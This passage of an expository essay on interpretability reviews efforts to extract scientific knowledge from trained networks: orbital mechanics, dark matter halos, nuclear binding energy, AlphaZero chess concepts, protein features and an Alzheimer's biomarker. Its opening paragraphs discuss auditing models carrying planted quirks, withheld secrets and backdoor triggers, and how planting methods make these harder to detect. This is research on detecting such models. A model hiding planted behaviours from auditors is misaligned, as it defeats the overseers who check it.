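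*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training directly. The researchers planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers, whichever method was used. Otherwise a tool might seem to work better on one model just because its quirk was stronger.

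Researchers tried activation oracles, the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and a method that amplifies the difference between the altered and original models. A tool's performance on the same quirk could vary widely depending on how the quirk was planted. The most realistic planting method, which mixed the quirk into the model's normal training data, often produced models that were harder to read. Quirks were usually even harder to find when a model had learned them by imitating another model's answers.

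Current tests therefore probably overstate how well the internal tools work, though nobody knows by how much. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise calls it unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. A tool did help to explain Claude's Russian answers, which came from faulty translations that nobody had planted, but one success is not enough to estimate how often such tools succeed.

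For someone who wants to learn from a model, the comparison with questioning may be too harsh. The model can put planted secrets into words but has learned to withhold them, so a trick such as prefilling only has to overcome the withholding. The model may have no words for a regularity that nobody has noticed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be impossible to verbalise, such as the hidden trigger of a planted backdoor. Prefilling wouldn't reveal such information, and a verbaliser might not either.

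The tests were also easier because the investigators knew there was something to find. In the study by Cywiński and colleagues, they also knew whether to look for a word, a gender or an instruction. The researchers could recognise a correct answer because they had chosen it themselves.

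## Scientific knowledge taken from trained models

Microscope AI is meant to produce knowledge that nobody has yet, so there is no known answer to compare a result with. Researchers have to check the result with a new measurement, an experiment, or evidence that people who learn it get better at a task.

Attempts to learn science from trained models have produced three kinds of results, which differ greatly in value. A *rediscovery* matches something people already knew, so it tests the tool without adding to science. A *new hypothesis* goes beyond what people knew but still needs a proper test. A *confirmed discovery* is a new hypothesis that has passed such a test.

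### Turning a network into an equation

The shortest descriptions extracted from trained models so far are formulas. *Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. A program starts with random combinations of variables, constants and operations such as addition and division. It keeps the ones that are accurate and simple, alters and recombines them, and repeats. The search soon becomes impractical on complicated data because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables and operations.

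Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, made the search easier by training a network first. Their method has four steps:

1. Build a network from separate parts that match the likely structure of the problem.
2. Train the whole network on the data.
3. Record what goes into each part and what comes out, and search for a formula that fits that part alone.
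4. Put the formulas in place of the parts and refit their constants to the original data.

The model for particles that attract or repel each other was a graph network. One part of the network takes two particles at a time and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up all the messages that reach a particle, and another part computes the particle's acceleration from the total. In Newtonian mechanics, the message would be the force between two particles, and the total would be the net force.

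#### Why separate parts help

Suppose the true relationship has the form

$$z=f\Big(\sum_j g(x_j)\Big)$$

and there are a billion candidate formulas for $f$ and another billion for $g$. A search on the raw data has to try them in pairs, which makes 10¹⁸ combinations. A trained network with this structure supplies the values of $g$ and $f$ separately, so the program can fit them one at a time and try only 2 billion formulas. At a million formulas a second, that takes 33 minutes instead of 32,000 years.

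The separation is not enough on its own, because if a message can contain 100 numbers, the network may spread the force across them in any way that the next part can undo. When Cranmer and colleagues simulated particles in two dimensions with a gravity-like force, the true force explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in the strongest message numbers. After they added a penalty on the size of the messages, which pushed most of the numbers towards zero, the true force explained 99 per cent.

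The improvement comes from adding the messages together in the middle of the network. The next part receives only the total, so the messages must encode information in a form that is still usable after they are summed. In a two-dimensional world, with only two numbers per message, almost the only encoding that works is the force itself, possibly rotated or stretched.

For springs, the formula that the search returned for one message number comes, apart from rounding and a tiny constant, to

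$$(0.60\,\Delta x+1.36\,\Delta y)\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the separations and $r$ is the distance. It is zero at a distance of 1 and changes sign there, as the force of a spring with natural length 1 should. The numbers 0.60 and 1.36 only give the direction along which the network happened to measure the force.

The penalty failed for electrically charged particles in two dimensions, where the force explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in the messages. When the researchers limited each message to two numbers, the force explained 95 per cent. They could tell which setting had worked by comparing the messages with the force laws they had written themselves, a check that isn't available to someone studying an unknown force.

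#### Newton's law from thirty years of orbits

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the method to real NASA data on the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They trained the network on 30 years of orbits and held back three years. The network didn't receive the masses. Instead, it divided the total force on each body by an adjustable number for that body, which served as its mass.

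The best formula for the messages was Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force is proportional to both masses and falls with the square of the distance:

$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

When the team re-estimated the masses using this formula, the results almost exactly matched the true values. The formula also predicted the orbits far more accurately than the network it came from.

However, the researchers had already built Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (every force has an equal and opposite one) into the network. They also made its predictions depend only on relative positions, and randomly rotated the data so that no direction in space was special. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues argue that no one can discover a theory without some such assumptions.

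Their result helps to explain the earlier experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose models predicted planetary orbits but showed no internal sign of Newtonian mechanics. A network without a separate place for forces can fit the orbits in many other ways. Posner and colleagues are therefore right that much of the explanatory structure has to be in the network before anyone looks for it, although the inverse-square law and the masses came from the data.

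#### A formula that nobody had

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem without a known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists would like to predict how dense the matter around a halo is from the halos nearby. The data were 215,854 halos from a computer simulation of the universe. The network linked each halo to its neighbours, 71 on average, and after training with the penalty each message seemed to contain only one informative number. The search gave

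$$\hat\delta_i=C_1+\frac{e_i}{C_2+C_3M_i},\qquad e_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{C_4+M_j}{C_5+(C_6\,|r_i-r_j|)^{C_7}}$$

Here $\hat\delta_i$ is the predicted excess density at halo $i$, each $M$ is a mass, $|r_i-r_j|$ is the distance between two halos and the seven $C$s are fitted constants. Heavy neighbours raise the predicted density, and nearer ones raise it more. The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a hand-designed formula and 0.421 for always guessing the same value. The hand-designed formula has only three constants, so part of the gain may come from flexibility that a cosmologist could also have added.

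In a further test, the researchers removed the halos in the densest surroundings, a fifth of the total, and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. The search found the same form of equation. On the removed halos, the network's error more than doubled, from 0.063 to 0.142, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

The formula is a new hypothesis. It summarises a simulation whose physical laws people had programmed, and Cranmer and colleagues didn't test it on real astronomical observations. They could explain why mass and distance appear in it, but left explaining its less familiar features for later work.

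### Known physics in a network of nuclei

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues looked for physics in a network that had no separate part for each physical quantity (*From Neurons to Neutrons*, 2024). The network predicted properties of atomic nuclei, mainly binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart. It received the numbers of protons $Z$ and neutrons $N$ as bare labels, much as the modular-addition network received its numbers. The data covered 3,363 nuclei.

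Physicists have had a good approximate formula for the binding energy since 1935. With $A=N+Z$, it is

$$E_B=a_VA-a_SA^{2/3}-a_C\frac{Z^2-Z}{A^{1/3}}-a_A\frac{(N-Z)^2}{A}+\delta(N,Z)$$

The first term grows with the volume of the nucleus. The next three subtract energy for its surface, the repulsion between protons, and any imbalance between the numbers of protons and neutrons. The last depends on whether $N$ and $Z$ are odd or even, because particles in a nucleus tend to pair up.

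To compare the network with this theory, the researchers applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to the last hidden layer. They then looked for components that resembled a physical term across all nuclei. The strongest component rose steadily with the size of the nucleus, like the volume term. Another flipped between odd and even numbers, like the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that is not in the 1935 formula. It resembled a correction from the later shell model, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 28 or 50, are unusually stable.

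Patterns like these can be misleading, because principal component analysis sometimes produces waves from data that contain none. Kitouni and colleagues checked that a few components were enough to recover most of the network's accuracy, so the components matter to its predictions. But the most striking pattern, a helix formed by the internal representations of successive numbers, did not appear in a network trained without weight decay, the penalty that shrinks weights, even though that network had somewhat comparable accuracy. The helix is therefore partly a product of the penalty and can't be read simply as a fact about nuclei.

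#### What the new formula leaves behind

The team also ran symbolic regression on two of the components and combined the results into a new formula:

$$E_B=b+a_2\,0.97^N+a_1\,u\,(A+2.5\,s)$$

In this formula, $u$ stands for $10^{-6}Z^2-0.09$ and $s$ for the wave $\sin(0.2Z-0.13N+0.25)$. The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ are fitted. The formula's typical error is about 4,600 keV (thousand electronvolts), compared with 8,000 for the 1935 formula on the same data. For iron-56, with 26 protons and 30 neutrons, it gives about 487,000 keV, 1 per cent below the measured value. For helium-4 it gives about −26,000 keV, which would mean the nucleus can't hold together. The 1935 formula is also unreliable for light nuclei, but its terms have physical meanings that indicate where it should fail.

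The comparison of errors is weak support for the new formula because it has ten fitted constants, while the old one has five. The study doesn't state whether the team refitted the old formula's constants to the same nuclei. The network did seem to make the search easier, since symbolic regression applied directly to the binding energies gave considerably worse formulas with the same number of constants.

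On the nuclei it had trained on, the network's error was only tens of keV, roughly a hundred times smaller than the formula's. Some of that precision may come from memorisation, but whatever the network has learned that physicists don't know must lie mostly in what the formula omits. With Newton's law, by contrast, the formula was more accurate than the network, because an exact short law existed and the network only approximated it.

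Kitouni and colleagues say that their formula is harder to interpret than the old one, and that a simple structure inside a network need not correspond to a simple theory. They were still working on expressing the network's corrections to the shell model in terms a physicist could understand. The study's rediscovery of known physics is convincing, but its new formula is tentative.

### Chess plans for grandmasters

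AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues nevertheless found that its network represented many chess concepts people already knew (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues then searched the same program for concepts that people don't have (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

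AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search that looks ahead. For a given position, the search yields the line of play it prefers and some inferior lines. The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, defines a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's activations that separates the two. With $z_t^+$ for the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ for those of an inferior line, the method solves

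$$\min_v\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+\ge v\cdot z_t^-\ \text{ for all }t$$

Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$ keeps most of them at zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a usable version must require a minimum gap between the two sides. If the preferred line works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

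#### Filtering out the useless and the familiar

The search for directions produces many candidates, most of them worthless or already known. To find new and useful ones more often, the researchers started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, then applied two filters.

The first test was whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. It improved significantly less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

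The second filter measured novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. Passing this filter is only modest evidence of novelty, because some players may know a plan that is missing from a sample of human games.

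#### Teaching without words

Four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each of them worked on three or four concepts:

1. They solved four puzzles for each concept, without knowing which concept a puzzle belonged to.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved a new set of puzzles based on the same concepts.

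Schut and colleagues report that all four players did better on the new set. However, each set had only 12 to 16 puzzles, and a player who solves a third of such puzzles would typically see a difference of about 19 percentage points between two sets of 12 by luck alone. But if studying had no effect, the chance that all four would improve is at most one in 16, so it is fairly likely that they learned something.

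It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The study describes no comparison group of players who studied other AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the student network. The grandmasters may have learned a particular concept, or a general feel for the moves AlphaZero tends to play. The answer key also came from AlphaZero, so the scores measure agreement with the program. This is a smaller problem in chess than in medicine, because AlphaZero's results against other players show that its moves are usually good.

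A grandmaster receives a handful of positions with their solutions and has to work out the concept alone, as chess students do with ordinary puzzle books. This is a very compact way to pass on knowledge, and because the method doesn't put the concept into words, it avoids the false statements that activation verbalisers make. But it works only with an expert who can generalise from four examples, and nobody can check the resulting idea against the network the way they could check a formula.

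Human concepts may also disappear in the deeper layers of such networks. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a different network, a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. The paper describes the deeper representations as alien, which is what Olah expected of models beyond human level. Accuracy could also have dropped because the network had finished using the human concept and no longer needed to represent it.

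### Features in biological models

Protein models learn from proteins' amino acid sequences, much as language models learn from text. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on one such model, ESM-2. Some of the features matched annotations in protein databases, which mark, for example, where a protein binds to another molecule. Others were coherent but matched no existing annotation, and *InterPLM* describes some of these as "potentially new protein motifs".

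Matches with known annotations are rediscoveries, but they can lead to new claims. Suppose a feature is active on nearly every protein with a certain kind of binding site, and on a few proteins whose database entries mention no such site. Either those few proteins lack the site or their entries are incomplete. *InterPLM* uses features this way to suggest missing annotations, which biologists could test in a laboratory.

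Features that match no known biological concept are harder to use. *InterPLM* uses a language model to describe them, but such descriptions can score well even for a network with random weights. This problem matters a little less for biology than for reading a model's knowledge, because a pattern that recurs across many proteins may be worth investigating whether the network learned it or only carried it over from the input. But if the pattern can be found just as well with a random network, there is no need to analyze a trained one to find it.

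#### Alzheimer's disease and the length of DNA fragments

In January 2026, Goodfire, where Cammarata works, published a more specific claim in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Goodfire had studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model built by the company Prima Mente and trained on human DNA, including data on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active.

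Blood contains loose fragments of DNA. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to process such fragments from 81 people, about half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and had trained a classifier on the results to detect the disease. Goodfire examined what the classifier relied on. Linear probes showed that the last layer of Pleiades represents both a fragment's methylation and its length. Probes can't show which of these the diagnosis depends on, so the team used a sparse autoencoder and traced how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The team hadn't expected this, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

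The next step was to do without Pleiades. The team calculated seven statistics about fragment length, such as the average, in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 measurements, they kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the data, and fitted a simple weighted sum. They did the same with the kinds of measurement that earlier studies had used, and tested everything on 25 people from a separate group:

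| Measurements | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three together | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Choosing 11 measurements out of 2,478 takes about 99 bits, and 12 coefficients at 32 bits each take 384, so the new classifier fits into under 500 bits. The weights of Pleiades, at 16 bits each, take over 100 billion bits. But people built the classifier from what was essentially a hint found in the model, that fragment length matters, so it is not a compressed version of Pleiades.

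With only 25 people in the test, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length could be tracking how the data were collected rather than the disease. In a test on Parkinson's disease, the classifier did no better than chance (0.51), which suggests that it isn't just detecting damaged brain cells in general. The biomarker is so far a new hypothesis with some early support, and larger trials were under way when the post appeared.

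### Which of these are discoveries

| Subject | What people obtained | Length | Check outside the model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | Newton's law and the masses | One line | Known law, real orbits | Rediscovery |
| Dark matter | Formula for density | One line, 7 constants | Other halos in the same simulation | New hypothesis |
| Nuclei | Known terms and a new formula | One line, 10 constants | Measured energies | Rediscovery, tentative new formula |
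| Chess | Unfamiliar plans | Four worked examples each | Four grandmasters | New hypothesis, partly confirmed |
| Proteins | Known sites and possible new motifs | One feature each | Existing annotations | Rediscovery and untested hypotheses |
| Alzheimer's | Fragment length as a marker | 11 measurements | 25 people | New hypothesis |

Based on the evidence in these studies, none of the new claims is a confirmed discovery yet. The chess claim comes closest, because people outside the research team used what they had learned and did better.

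All the models had narrow subjects. Even Pleiades, which is as large as some language models, processes only DNA, so an expert knows roughly what its features could be about. The existence of a compact law explains only some of the successes. Gravity has one and nuclei have an approximate one, but nobody has written down a law behind the chess plans or the biomarker. In those cases, the extraction worked because a small part of what the model had learned was useful on its own.

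The rediscoveries depended most on experts who could recognise the answer. Physicists could interpret the staircase in the nuclear network only because they already had the shell model, and the terms that nobody recognised in the dark matter formula remain unexplained. For claims that go beyond existing knowledge, an easy test seems more important than recognition. A grandmaster can try a chess puzzle in an afternoon, and a simulation can supply more halos to test the formula on, but a suspected protein motif needs laboratory work.

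The physics results also depended on networks with parts that correspond to physical quantities, such as forces. A language model has no component reserved for forces or any other quantity a scientist might want to isolate, so symbolic regression can't be applied to it in the same way. Researchers would first have to find the right part with tools such as circuit tracing or parameter decomposition.

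#### Whether the network was necessary

If people could have got the same result from the data alone, studying the trained model added nothing. Cranmer's and Kitouni's teams both have evidence that it helped, because searching the data directly was impractical in one case and gave worse formulas in the other. In chess, the games alone wouldn't reveal which directions in the model's activations separate good plans from bad ones, although players have always learned from the published games of stronger opponents.

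The case is weakest for the biomarker. Cancer researchers already used fragment length to detect disease, so someone could have tried it on Alzheimer's and selected measurements the same way without examining the inside of Pleiades. Goodfire describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning the model helped the team decide which of many possible signals to test first. That is a sensible use of the model, but much more modest than reading out what it has learned about the disease.

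### The extractions nobody hears about

Researchers seldom publish failed attempts to learn something from a model, so we can't infer from the published cases how often such attempts succeed. Google DeepMind's account of its failure to understand how a model looks up athletes' sports is a rare exception, as is Anthropic's estimate that circuit tracing gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts.

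Selection also happens within a study. Schut and colleagues state how many candidates each filter removed, so readers can see that the grandmasters received a highly selected set of candidates. Cranmer and colleagues list both the force laws their search recovered and those it missed. Kitouni's team compared many components with many physical terms, so some pairs would have looked alike by chance. A resemblance as detailed as the staircase is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a smooth upward trend could match almost any quantity that grows with the size of a nucleus.

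Rediscoveries have a further advantage over new discoveries. A researcher who knows the answer can change the network, the penalty or the number of message components until the answer appears, and then stop. Knowing the answer can also guide the choice of which laws to build in. It's hard to say how much of the success with Newton's law would carry over to a force that no one has described.

When studies are small, publishing only the successes can produce a false finding. A marker with no predictive value will still have a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 0.5 in about one test in 40. If 40 teams each tested a marker suggested by a biological model and only the team with the best result published, readers would see a result much like the one for fragment length. Nothing suggests this happened with Pleiades, but only a test in a larger group of patients can rule it out.
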